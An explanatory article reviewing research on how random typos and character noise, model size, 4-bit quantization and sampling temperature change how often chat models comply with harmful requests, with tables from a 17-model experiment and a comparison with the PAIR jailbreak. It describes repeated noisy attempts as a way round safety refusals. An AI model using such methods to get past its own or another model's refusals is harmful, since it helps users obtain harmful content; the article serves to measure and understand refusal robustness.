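# How model size, quantization and sampling temperature affect safety refusals under random input noise

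## Refusals, random noise and the three settings

A large language model is a program that continues text. A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Llama, is a language model trained further to answer users' messages. Part of that training teaches it to decline requests for harmful help. A refusal is an answer that declines such a request, and compliance is an answer whose content helps fulfil it.

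A few random characters in a request can make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse. Three settings might affect how often this happens: the number of parameters in the model, the numerical precision at which they are stored, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Anyone who runs an openly released model chooses all three, often just to fit their hardware.

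### How a model comes to refuse

A chat model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model processes the whole conversation, including the answer so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule uses the scores to pick one token, the program appends it, and the step repeats. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the opening of an answer strongly influences the rest.

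Refusal training starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give it prompts paired with ideal answers and adjust it so that each token of the ideal answer becomes more probable. Some of these pairs match a harmful prompt with a refusal, and only a small share is needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that models answer about 95% of harmful prompts safely when such pairs make up about 5% of the training set. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. The model writes its own answers, a scoring model trained on human preferences grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Refusal training also tends to cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026)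 attributes this to harmless wording in the harmful training prompts, which models learn to treat as a cue to refuse.

Much of the change from safety training is in the first few tokens of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when each answer was started for it with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model can therefore complete a refusal without any safety training, once the opening is supplied. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), the later tokens of a refusal follow so naturally from the earlier ones that training has little to correct in them, so its adjustments are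 concentrated in the first tokens. Qi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning doesn't fix this, because a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

This account fits the models of 2023 and 2024 best. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding whether to comply. In that model, the effect of training spreads over the whole assessment and peaks near the decision. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and found that training on written-out reasoning produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. OpenAI went further with GPT-5 by making the choice between refusing and complying less binary. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues,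 2025) explains that the reward for an answer is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a cautious overview can earn more than a flat refusal.

### Random noise and who makes it

Random input noise means random changes to a prompt, made without feedback from the model. An optimised attack tries many changes and uses the model's responses or its gradients (which show how small changes would affect the scores) to keep those that bring it closer to complying. Testing with an optimised attack estimates how badly refusals fail when someone looks for the worst case, while testing with noise estimates how the model handles an ordinary prompt that has been slightly damaged. A model can do well under noise and still fail under an optimised attack. Random noise has been studied much less as a threat to refusals. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues,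 2024) is the main exception, and its experiment varies all three settings.

Typing errors are the obvious source of random input noise. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) had 168,960 volunteers copy sentences on computer keyboards, and the volunteers left an average of 1.17% of characters wrong. The figure was 2.3% on phones in *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019), a study of 37,370 volunteers. These people knew they were taking a typing test, so everyday messages may well contain more errors. In *WaLLM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) found spelling errors in 9% of a sample of typed queries from a small deployment of a WhatsApp chatbot.

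A 100-character prompt would thus contain one or two wrong characters. Vega and colleagues mostly altered 5% of the characters, drawing the new ones evenly from all those a keyboard can print. Real typing errors are more regular. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) lists replacement, insertion, deletion and transposition as the core types, and notes that the replacement is typically a neighbouring key. Laboratory noise is therefore more frequent and less regular than real typing errors, so results obtained with it don't apply directly to them.

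Prompts can also contain errors from software that reads scanned pages. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) applied such software to old newspapers and used language models to correct the output. The best combination still got 1.53% of characters and 4.93% of words wrong.

Some users try again after getting an answer. The chatbot that Eltigani and colleagues built had a button for a second answer from a stronger model, and it accounted for roughly a quarter of casual and regular users' activity with the interactive features. Those were everyday questions, many of them about health, but retrying also matters for refusals because someone who retypes a request introduces new typos, and someone who resubmits it unchanged may get a new random draw. For this reason, many experiments report a k-attempt compliance rate, which is the share of harmful prompts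 with which the model complies in at least one of k attempts, or in more than a stated fraction of them.

### Temperature

The random draw works as follows. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the model's sampling rule gives it the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Mathematicians know this formula as the softmax. Dividing by a small *T* stretches the differences between scores and favours the leader; a large *T* shrinks them and gives unlikely tokens more of a chance.

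Suppose a harmful prompt leaves only two plausible opening tokens, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to compliance, and the refusing token's score is higher by *d*. At temperature *T*, the probability of sampling the complying token is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>*d/T*</sup>). With *d* = 3, this is 4.7% at *T* = 1 and 1.4% at *T* = 0.7. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs use greedy decoding, which picks the highest-scoring token every time and in this example always leads to a refusal.

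| Lead of the refusing token (*d*) | Compliance at *T* = 0 | at *T* = 0.7 | at *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 19.3% | 26.9% |
| −0.5 | 100% | 67.1% | 62.2% |

The lower rows show what noise could do by shifting the scores. If a typo cuts the lead from 3 to 1, greedy decoding hides the damage completely, while compliance at temperature 1 rises from 4.7% to 26.9%. If the typo pushes the lead below zero, the greedy answer flips outright, and now a higher temperature *reduces* compliance, because it gives the refusal another chance. So the formula alone can't settle whether a higher temperature makes noise more dangerous. It depends on how far the noise moves the scores, which only measurement can tell. (Real vocabularies run to many thousands of tokens, and a model can also change course later in an answer.)

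Greedy decoding is also less repeatable in practice than in theory. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran each harmful prompt five times at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text all five times for 73.4% of the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. Larsen thinks the likely cause is tiny rounding differences in GPU arithmetic.

Not every user can change the temperature. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message stating that only the default temperature of 1 is available, whereas Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) still refer to requests that set another temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6. People who run open models on their own machines can set it freely.

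### Size and precision

Parameter count is the number of adjustable values in a model, most of them weights that multiply signals as they pass through the network. Llama 2 7B has about seven billion. The count indicates how much memory a model needs and roughly how much it can learn, but not what it has learned.

Developers usually release models in families of several sizes, but the models in a family often differ in other ways too, so comparing them often doesn't isolate the effect of size. Phi 3 Small, from Microsoft, splits text into tokens with a different vocabulary from Phi 3 Mini, so one typo can break the same word into different pieces for the two models. The amount of training text and the safety data may also differ. Vega and colleagues suggest the safety data as one reason why safety doesn't consistently change with size in their results, but this is a guess they did not test.

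Precision is easier to isolate, because anyone can store a finished model's weights with fewer bits. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) describes quantizing the weights after training as the most widely adopted kind of quantization in practice, because it takes little computation. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, 8 gigabytes at 8 bits and 4 at 4 bits, plus a small overhead.

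The simplest quantization method rounds each weight to the nearest step on an evenly spaced scale. On a symmetric scale, eight bits allow whole numbers from −127 to 127, so if the largest weight in a group is 0.80, one step is 0.80/127, or about 0.0063. Four bits allow only −7 to 7, so one step is 0.80/7, or about 0.114.

| Original weight | 8-bit integer | Value after 8-bit rounding | 4-bit integer | Value after 4-bit rounding |
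|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 127 | 0.800 | 7 | 0.800 |
| 0.37 | 59 | 0.372 | 3 | 0.343 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.000 |

Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights only slightly, but rounding to 4 bits reduces the smallest weight to zero. One such error has little effect, but billions of them can shift the token scores. If the refusing token's lead was narrow, even a small shift can put another token ahead of it.

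In the experiments, W8A8 means 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the intermediate signals that the network computes as it runs, and W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Two common tools, GPTQ and AWQ, improve on plain rounding. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to cancel part of the error. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most to its output, then rescales them before rounding to reduce their rounding error. GGUF is a file format, popular for running models on personal computers, that can hold weights at any of several precisions. "A 4-bit model" is therefore a loose description, and two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently.

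### Level of compliance and sensitivity to noise

The compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test prompts that a model complies with. Baseline compliance is the compliance rate on unchanged prompts. The noise effect is the compliance rate with noise minus baseline compliance, for the same model and settings.

Suppose two models are each given 100 harmful prompts. Model A complies with 60 as written and 63 after noise is added, a noise effect of 3 points. Model B complies with 5 and then 25, a noise effect of 20 points. Judged only by compliance under noise, A would seem more fragile, even though noise affects B more. A's noise effect is small partly because it had only 40 refusals to lose, but B also lost a larger share of its refusals, 21% against 7.5% for A.

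Tests by Vega and colleagues show a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 34.9% of unchanged prompts, and randomly deleting characters, with 25 attempts per prompt, added 9.3 percentage points. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had a standing instruction to answer safely, started at 9.1% and gained 10.7 points. The extra instruction makes the comparison uneven, but GPT-4o's baseline was almost four times as high and its noise effect was slightly smaller. Changing model size, precision or temperature can likewise shift the baseline, the noise effect or both, and readers can't tell which changed if a study reports only compliance under noise.

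### Judges and their errors

All of these rates depend on the judge, which is the model, rule or person that labels each answer as refusal or compliance. The crudest judges search for phrases such as "I cannot" and count every answer without one as compliance, even gibberish. Most recent work uses a language model with written criteria, and the choice of judge can change the measured rate considerably. Agnihotri and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B at full precision complied with 14.67% of prompts from the SORRY-Bench test set according to one model judge, and with 35.92% according to another. They attribute the difference to the judges, but the first set of runs also placed worked examples before each prompt, which may explain some of it.

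Much of the difficulty in labelling answers comes from partial ones. Larsen used three labels (refuse, partial, comply) and had two model judges label about 35,000 answers. They agreed on 89.1%. The most common disagreement, with 1,580 cases, was over answers that one judge labelled a refusal and the other labelled partial. If more developers train models to give cautious overviews, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, more answers will be hard to place between those two labels. A single judge can also label identical texts differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Larsen's two judges, which ran at temperature 1, did so for 9 of the 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 7B had given five identical answers.

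A false positive occurs when the judge labels a harmless answer as compliance, and a false negative when it misses real compliance. Repeated attempts magnify false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 25 refusals is 1 − 0.99<sup>25</sup>, or 22%. Vega and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,220 cases they checked by hand. When none of the answers really complied, the judge reported compliance for 2.4% of unchanged prompts, but for 19.7% of prompts with randomly replaced characters if one flagged answer in 25 was enough to count. That difference alone would produce an apparent noise effect of 17 points on prompts the model had refused every time. Requiring at least three flagged answers cut the false positives to 4.9%, but missed 10.2% of the cases in which the model had complied.

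## An experiment that varies all three settings: design and the effect of noise

Those hand-checked answers come from an experiment on 17 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Vega and colleagues changed one setting at a time. For example, they used greedy decoding in the comparisons of model size and of precision, so the results don't show how a 4-bit model behaves at temperature 1. All the results also depend on a more basic measurement of how much noise changes compliance when the settings stay fixed.

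### Models, prompts and kinds of noise

All the models are openly released: Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 from Meta, Phi 3 from Microsoft, Qwen 2 from Alibaba, and versions of Mistral, Vicuna and Zephyr. They range from half a billion to 14 billion parameters, and a few are copies trained further to resist attacks. The basic measurement uses eight models with roughly seven or eight billion parameters each, at full precision and with no system prompt.

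Each model received the 450 harmful prompts of SORRY-Bench. Some are requests for help with violent crime, malware or terrorism. Others are requests for things many people would consider mild, such as legal or financial advice or text promoting a religion. A high baseline on SORRY-Bench can therefore reflect a permissive policy as well as weak refusal training.

A program then randomly changed each prompt 25 times for each of six kinds of noise. Three kinds insert a single block of random characters at the start of the prompt, at the end or at a random position. The other three replace, insert or delete individual characters throughout the text. At the default strength of 5%, a block at the start or end leaves every original word intact, whereas scattered noise can damage several words.

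Each model produced 67,500 answers to noised prompts under greedy decoding alone (450 prompts × 6 kinds of noise × 25 copies). A judge model built for SORRY-Bench labelled the answers because there were far too many for people to read.

### When 25 answers count as compliance

The experiment needed a rule for turning 25 labels into one verdict on a prompt. Let *s<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if the judge labels answer *j* to prompt *i* as compliance and 0 if it doesn't. With *n* prompts and *k* attempts at each, the compliance rate is

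$$r_{k,\gamma} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij} > k\gamma\right]$$

where the bold **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold *γ* is a fraction of the attempts. With *k* = 25 and *γ* = 0, one flagged answer is enough. With *γ* = 0.04, the count must exceed one, so it takes two flagged answers, and with *γ* = 0.08 it takes three.

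Vega and colleagues used their 1,220 hand-checked cases, each a set of 25 answers, to choose the thresholds. Three of the researchers divided the cases among themselves. For each case, the reader decided whether at least one answer contained anything that could directly help with the request. Content that was merely on topic didn't count.

For each kind of noise, the team picked the threshold *γ* that gave the lowest average of the false positive and false negative rates, because the judge makes more errors with some kinds of noise than others. With a threshold of one flagged answer, the false positive rate was 5.5% for blocks at the start of the prompt and 19.7% for replaced characters, so using that threshold for both would have exaggerated the difference between them.

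The table gives the chosen thresholds and the error rates that remained. The effects in the last two columns are averages over the five models with the more substantial refusal training: the three Llama models, Phi 3 Small and Qwen 2 7B.

| Kind of noise | Flagged answers needed | False positives | False negatives | Average noise effect (points) | After a rough correction for judge errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
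| None | 1 | 2.4% | 7.8% | – | – |
| Block at the end | 1 | 12.5% | 2.7% | 5.1 | −4.6 |
| Block at the start | 1 | 5.5% | 4.4% | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Block at a random position | 3 | 6.5% | 10.2% | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Replaced characters | 3 | 4.9% | 10.2% | 14.1 | 15.0 |
| Inserted characters | 2 | 7.3% | 10.0% | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Deleted characters | 2 | 10.7% | 7.8% | 16.8 | 12.7 |

Scattered character changes had two to three times the effect of inserted blocks. The thresholds can't explain this gap, because two of the three block types needed only one flagged answer to meet theirs.

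The last column corrects the noise effect for the judge's errors, which Vega and colleagues did not do. If the true compliance rate is *c* and the judge's false positive and false negative rates are *a* and *b*, the measured rate is *c*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *c*)*a*. Solving for *c* with and without noise gives an estimate of the corrected effect. Scattered noise still has an effect of 11 to 15 points, but inserted blocks have little effect. Deletion also no longer has a larger effect than replacement, because the judge wrongly flags more answers as compliant when the prompts have deleted characters.

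This correction is crude because it applies error rates from the whole labelled sample to five particular models. The negative value for blocks at the end suggests that those rates don't fit the five models exactly. The rates are also uncertain. An even split of the 1,220 sets over the seven rows would give each about 174, and only one person read each set, so we don't know how often two readers would have agreed. The team also estimated the errors on the same labels used to choose the thresholds, which tends to make the errors look smaller than they are. The ranking of scattered noise above inserted blocks still looks reliable, but the exact number of points for any one kind of noise is much less certain.

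### How much compliance the noise added

The most effective kind of noise added 11.6 to 21.6 points on the five models with more refusal training. The table also covers three models that already complied with many unchanged prompts. In the last two columns, every model had the system prompt that Meta wrote for Llama 2, a standing instruction to be helpful but safe.

| Model | Baseline compliance | Largest noise effect (points) | Baseline with safety instruction | Largest noise effect with safety instruction (points) |
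|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 15.1% | 14.7 | 4.2% | 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.6% | 16.4 | 9.1% | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14.0% | 11.6 | 8.2% | 8.7 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 21.3 | 20.0% | 22.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B Instruct | 46.7% | 21.6 | 37.8% | 20.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 65.3% | 20.9 | 29.6% | 24.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 20.0 | 25.6% | 18.4 |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | 85.6% | 11.1 | 62.4% | 23.1 |

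With 450 prompts, an effect of about 15 points has a margin of error of three or four points from the choice of prompts alone. Picking the largest of six effects for each model also inflates the figures slightly, but neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the whole effect.

Without the thresholds, a single flagged answer would count as compliance, and the largest effect would rise from 21.3 to 39.1 points on Phi 3 Small and from 14.7 to 25.3 on Llama 2. The paper first appeared on 5 November 2024, and its authors revised it a month later. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) includes a summary, written by GPT-4o, that still gives the older figures. It puts the gains at 20 to 26% for aligned models, which is higher than the calibrated results in the revised version.

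Noise had the smallest effect on Zephyr of the eight models only because Zephyr rarely refused even without noise. Noise could add at most 14.4 points to the baseline, and it added 11.1. When the safety instruction lowered the baseline to 62.4%, the noise effect doubled.

The safety instruction helped the Llama models most. It reduced both their baseline compliance and the effect of noise, and Llama 2's compliance under its most effective noise fell from 29.8% to 11.1%. Even so, noise multiplied Llama 2's compliance by 2.6 with the instruction and by about 2 without it, so the refusals that the instruction added were not especially robust to noise. For Mistral, the instruction cut the baseline by 36 points, more than half, but noise then raised compliance by 24 points. The instruction raised Phi 3 Small's baseline from 16.7% to 20.0%, although Vega and colleagues write that it lowered baseline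 compliance as expected. They used one instruction for all eight models without optimizing the wording for each, so the results for the models from other developers may understate what a tailored instruction could do.

They also tried noise strengths of 7.5% and 10%. The effect of scattered noise tended to grow with its strength, while the effect of inserted blocks stayed about the same. They take this as a sign that a model can ignore a block of gibberish that leaves the tokens of the original prompt mostly intact.

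The experiment included one closed model, GPT-4o, tested through OpenAI's API on 7 November 2024, again with greedy decoding. Deletion added the most, 9.3 points on a baseline of 34.9%. Replacing characters added 5.3 points, and the other four kinds of noise added between 2.7 and 3.8. The rough correction for judge errors would leave about 5 points for both deletion and replacement.

Vega and colleagues call GPT-4o much safer than the open models they tested. The effect of noise supports this claim, but the compliance rates seem to conflict with it. Four of the eight open models complied less often than GPT-4o both at baseline and on prompts with deleted characters (25.6% to 40.0%, against 44.2% for GPT-4o).

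All of these effects are small compared with those of an optimised attack. The same team tested PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request based on the answers. When one flagged answer counted as compliance for both methods, PAIR added 83.8 points on Llama 2 with 27 attempts per prompt, while the best noise added 25.3 with 25. This comparison probably overstates PAIR's advantage somewhat, because its rewrites often soften the request. An answer that the judge labels as compliance may therefore be less harmful, whereas random noise mostly preserves the request's meaning.

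### One answer against twenty-five

The main weakness of the design is its baseline. Under greedy decoding, the model gives the same answer every time it receives the unchanged prompt, apart from the small rounding differences that Larsen observed. The 25 noised copies are different prompts, so they can produce 25 different answers. The model therefore has 25 chances to comply with noise and only one without it, and some of the measured effect would appear even if noise made the model no more compliant on average.

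A made-up example shows how large this effect can get. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts and complies with the other 50, and noise has a 10% chance of flipping the answer to any given copy of a prompt, in either direction. With one noised copy of each prompt, the model still complies with 50 on average, because the flips cancel out. Now suppose each prompt is submitted as 25 noised copies and counts as compliance if the model complies with at least two. Nearly all of the 50 prompts it originally complied with will count. About 73% of the 50 it originally refused will count too, since that is the chance of at least two flips in 25 independent tries. The compliance rate therefore rises by about 36 points, to about 86%, even though the noise favours neither answer.

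Under this rule, a few compliant answers are enough to reclassify a prompt as compliant, but nearly all 25 answers must be refusals to reclassify it as refused. The rule therefore detects almost none of the refusals that noise creates. Requiring two or three flagged answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Vega and colleagues introduced those thresholds for a different reason, to account for the judge's mistakes.

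Comparing 25 noised prompts with one clean prompt may be right for a developer who worries about a persistent user of a system with greedy decoding, because that user gains nothing by resubmitting the same text but does gain something by adding typos. It is the wrong comparison for a user who mistypes a request once. All the effects in the tables are based on 25 attempts, and the effect of a single noised prompt could be much smaller or even negative.

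Isolating the effect of noise requires sampling the unchanged prompt 25 times as well. The runs at temperatures 0.7 and 1 do this, and much of the noise effect disappears in them. By contrast, *Augmentation-based jailbreaking reveals critical flaws in AI models* (TechTalks, 2024) reports that when Hughes and colleagues made many repeated attempts with random text changes, the changes accounted for most of the success and a higher temperature helped only a little.

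### Tests on later models

No known study has replicated the experiment on newer models. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) ran the closest later test, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion parameters. It made 100 noised copies of each of 100 prompts and sampled 200 answers to each copy, for two million answers in total. Sampling many answers to each copy lets researchers tell whether a compliant answer came from unusually effective noise or from chance in sampling, which they cannot do using greedy decoding with one answer per copy.

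The two experiments are hard to compare directly, though. *Escaping Alignment* took its text changes from Hughes and colleagues. These changes switch letters between upper and lower case and shuffle the letters inside words, and at the strength used they alter far more than 5% of the prompt. The experiments also used different judges, and *Escaping Alignment* used character noise only as a control. Its main runs, with 400 prompts, left the text alone and added noise to the model's internal numerical representation of the user's message.

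*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of closed models, made more than 3,200 runs on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. It varied the wording of requests while keeping their meaning, and did not add random characters. The models mostly refused, but the stability of their refusals depended strongly on the kind of material requested and only weakly on the phrasing. GPT-4o refused more consistently than GPT-4.1 and gave fewer partial answers. The study concludes that testing only one wording per request systematically overestimates how robust a model's refusals are.

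## What that experiment found about size, precision and temperature

Vega and colleagues repeated the basic measurement on models of other sizes, on quantized copies of the same eight models, and at temperatures of 0.7 and 1. Larger models mostly complied less, but noise often raised their compliance by about as much as it did for smaller ones. Storing the weights in 8 bits made hardly any difference, while storing them in 4 bits made several models clearly more sensitive to noise. Raising the temperature mainly affected the results for unchanged prompts. When models had 25 tries at the unchanged prompts, as they did at the noisy ones, noise often didn't raise compliance any further.

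Getting the noise effect out of the published tables takes some arithmetic. For size and precision, they give compliance rates only for a reference model, which is the smallest in its family or the full-precision original. Every other model appears as a difference from the reference under the same kind of noise. If the reference has a noise effect *E*, and another model differs from it by Δ*B* on unchanged prompts and by Δ*N* under noise, that model's noise effect is

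$$E' = E + \Delta N - \Delta B$$

Vicuna 13B, for example, complied with 32.0% of unchanged prompts and 46.2% of prompts with noise, compared with 41.3% and 55.6% for Vicuna 7B. The 13B model's compliance was 9.3 points lower without noise and 9.4 points lower with it, so the noise effect fell by only 0.1 points, from 14.3 to 14.2.

The reference rates and the differences are published figures. The other rates and most of the noise effects for size and precision are calculated from them, so their last digits may be slightly off. Unless another measure is named, compliance under noise is the average over the six kinds of noise, using 25 noisy copies of each prompt and the calibrated thresholds.

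### Model size

The comparison covers ten models in four families, all under greedy decoding.

| Model | Parameters | Baseline compliance | Compliance under noise | Noise effect (points) | Effect of scattered noise only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 7 billion | 15.1% | 24.2% | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 13 billion | 14.0% | 21.5% | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| Phi 3 Mini | 3.8 billion | 20.2% | 38.3% | 18.1 | 26.2 |
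| Phi 3 Small | 7 billion | 16.7% | 30.2% | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| Phi 3 Medium | 14 billion | 29.1% | 48.2% | 19.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 2 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 48.0% | 71.4% | 23.4 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 34.2% | 48.2% | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 7 billion | 46.7% | 61.1% | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 7 billion | 41.3% | 55.6% | 14.3 | 18.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 13 billion | 32.0% | 46.2% | 14.2 | 20.2 |

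In three of the four families, the largest model complied less than the smallest, both with and without noise. The exception was Phi 3, whose Medium version complied with 40 more of the 450 unchanged prompts than Mini did, and also complied more under every kind of noise. In the Qwen 2 family, the middle model (1.5B) complied least, and the 7B model's compliance rate on unchanged prompts was 12.5 percentage points higher. Some of the other gaps were tiny. Llama 2 13B complied with five fewer unchanged prompts than Llama 2 7B, which could easily be chance.

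Compared with the smallest model in its family, each larger model differs more in its compliance under noise than in its noise effect. Vicuna is the clearest case, because the larger model's entire advantage was already present in the baseline. Phi 3 Medium complied 9.9 points more often than Mini under noise and 8.9 points more often at baseline.

Qwen 2 behaves differently. The 0.5B and 7B versions had almost the same baseline, yet noise added 23.4 points to the smaller model and 14.4 to the larger one. A block of random characters at the end of the prompt also affected the smaller model more (16.9 points against 10.0). That block leaves every word whole, so a failure to recognise harmful requests with broken words can't fully explain the gap.

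Some of these comparisons change when the effect of noise is measured as the share of refusals lost instead of in points. Vicuna 13B refused more often than Vicuna 7B without noise, and it lost 21% of its refusals, compared with 24% for the 7B model, so the larger model was slightly more robust on this measure. Qwen 2 7B lost 27% of its refusals and Qwen 2 1.5B lost 21%, although their losses in points were nearly equal. Phi 3 Medium did no better than Phi 3 Mini on either measure.

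The thresholds matter less here. Counting one flagged answer in 25 as compliance for every kind of noise raises all the rates under noise, but the order within each family stays the same. Vicuna's two noise effects become 20.2 and 20.7 points, still almost identical.

Among the ten models in the table, baseline compliance differed more between developers than between sizes. For models with about seven billion parameters, it ranged from 15.1% for Llama 2 to 46.7% for Qwen 2, a gap of 31.6 points. The widest gap between sizes within a family was 13.8 points. Four families with two or three sizes each are too few to establish a trend with size.

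### Numerical precision

For this comparison, the team quantized each of the eight models from the basic measurement in two ways. Both versions of a model share the same training, so any difference between them comes from the quantization.

Quantizing to W8A8 (8-bit weights and activations) barely changed the results. Across eight models, each tested on unchanged prompts and six kinds of noise, no compliance rate moved by more than 4 points. The noise effect rose in seven of the eight models, but by no more than 2.1 points, and most of the rise came from small drops in the baseline.

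W4A16 quantization, which uses 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, had larger and less uniform effects. Each cell in the table shows the full-precision figure followed by the 4-bit figure.

| Model | Baseline compliance | Compliance under noise | Noise effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 15.1% → 13.3% | 24.2% → 25.6% | 9.1 → 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.6% → 24.7% | 30.5% → 41.0% | 6.9 → 16.3 |
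| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14.0% → 18.0% | 19.4% → 24.9% | 5.4 → 6.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 65.3% → 72.9% | 84.3% → 92.6% | 19.0 → 19.7 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% → 21.8% | 30.2% → 36.3% | 13.5 → 14.5 |
| Qwen 2 7B Instruct | 46.7% → 21.6% | 61.1% → 48.1% | 14.4 → 26.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% → 41.1% | 55.6% → 63.0% | 14.3 → 21.9 |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | 85.6% → 88.0% | 95.0% → 96.7% | 9.4 → 8.7 |

Seven of the eight 4-bit models complied more under noise than their originals did, but the damage did not always show on clean prompts. Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi 3 Small became 4 to 8 points more compliant with or without noise, and their noise effects hardly changed. An ordinary safety test after quantization could have caught that increase. The same test would have missed the change in Llama 3 and Vicuna. Their compliance on clean prompts moved by about one point or less, but the noise effect more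 than doubled in Llama 3 and grew by half in Vicuna.

The 4-bit version of Llama 3 complied with only five more of the 450 unchanged prompts than the original did, but with 77 more when characters were replaced. This raised the effect of that kind of noise from 10.2 to 26.2 points. With the threshold set to one flagged answer throughout, the average noise effect still rises from 13.0 to 24.1 points. Rounding may have narrowed the refusing token's lead without reversing it, so that a typo was then enough to reverse it. This is a guess, because Vega and colleagues did not measure the token scores.

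This scoring rule can make a fairly modest loosening of each refusal look dramatic, so a doubled effect over 25 attempts does not mean that a single typo became twice as dangerous. Suppose each noised copy of a prompt has an independent 5% chance of drawing a compliant answer. The chance of at least three such answers in 25 is then about 13%. If the chance per copy rises to 10%, the chance of at least three rises to 46%. The unchanged prompt gets only one greedy answer, so it would not show the same loosening.

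Qwen 2 is the only model whose compliance fell after quantization. Its 4-bit version complied with 21.6% of unchanged prompts, less than half the original rate. This is partly because its answers got worse, and a muddled answer doesn't count as help with a harmful request, so the drop isn't a sign of better refusals. Noise brought much of the compliance back. Even blocks of random characters added about 25 points, compared with 9.8 at full precision, and nearly matched the effect of scattered changes. If the quantized model's answers vary a lot in quality, 25 different copies of a prompt give it 25 chances to produce a usable one, and some of the larger noise effect may come from that rather than from weaker refusals.

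Noise pushed the 4-bit versions of Zephyr and Mistral above 92%, which left little room for a larger effect in percentage points. As a share of the refusals a model gave without noise, the loss was larger in the 4-bit version of all eight models. That share rose from 9% to 22% for Llama 3 and from 55% to 73% for Mistral. It rose by only about two percentage points for Llama 3.1 and Phi 3 Small, which is too little to support a conclusion. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same size and developer, so even closely related models can respond quite differently to 4-bit rounding.

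People whose hardware has limited memory often have to choose between a small model at high precision and a larger one at 4 bits. These results can't guide that choice, because the team quantized only models with seven or eight billion parameters.

### Temperature

At temperatures of 0.7 and 1, the unchanged prompts get 25 real chances too, which removes the main weakness of the greedy comparison.

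The next table covers scattered noise, averaged over replaced, inserted and deleted characters. Each cell gives the figures at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1, in that order. The baselines and noise effects are published figures, and the last column is their sum.

| Model | Baseline compliance (%) | Effect of scattered noise (points) | Compliance under scattered noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 15.1 / 23.6 / 26.0 | 13.6 / 5.6 / 4.4 | 28.7 / 29.2 / 30.4 |
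| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.6 / 38.7 / 44.9 | 12.1 / 2.5 / −0.3 | 35.7 / 41.2 / 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14.0 / 23.6 / 34.0 | 7.0 / −3.3 / −13.4 | 21.0 / 20.3 / 20.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 65.3 / 89.3 / 91.6 | 20.4 / −1.3 / −1.0 | 85.7 / 88.0 / 90.6 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7 / 33.3 / 40.0 | 20.2 / 5.8 / 3.8 | 36.9 / 39.1 / 43.8 |
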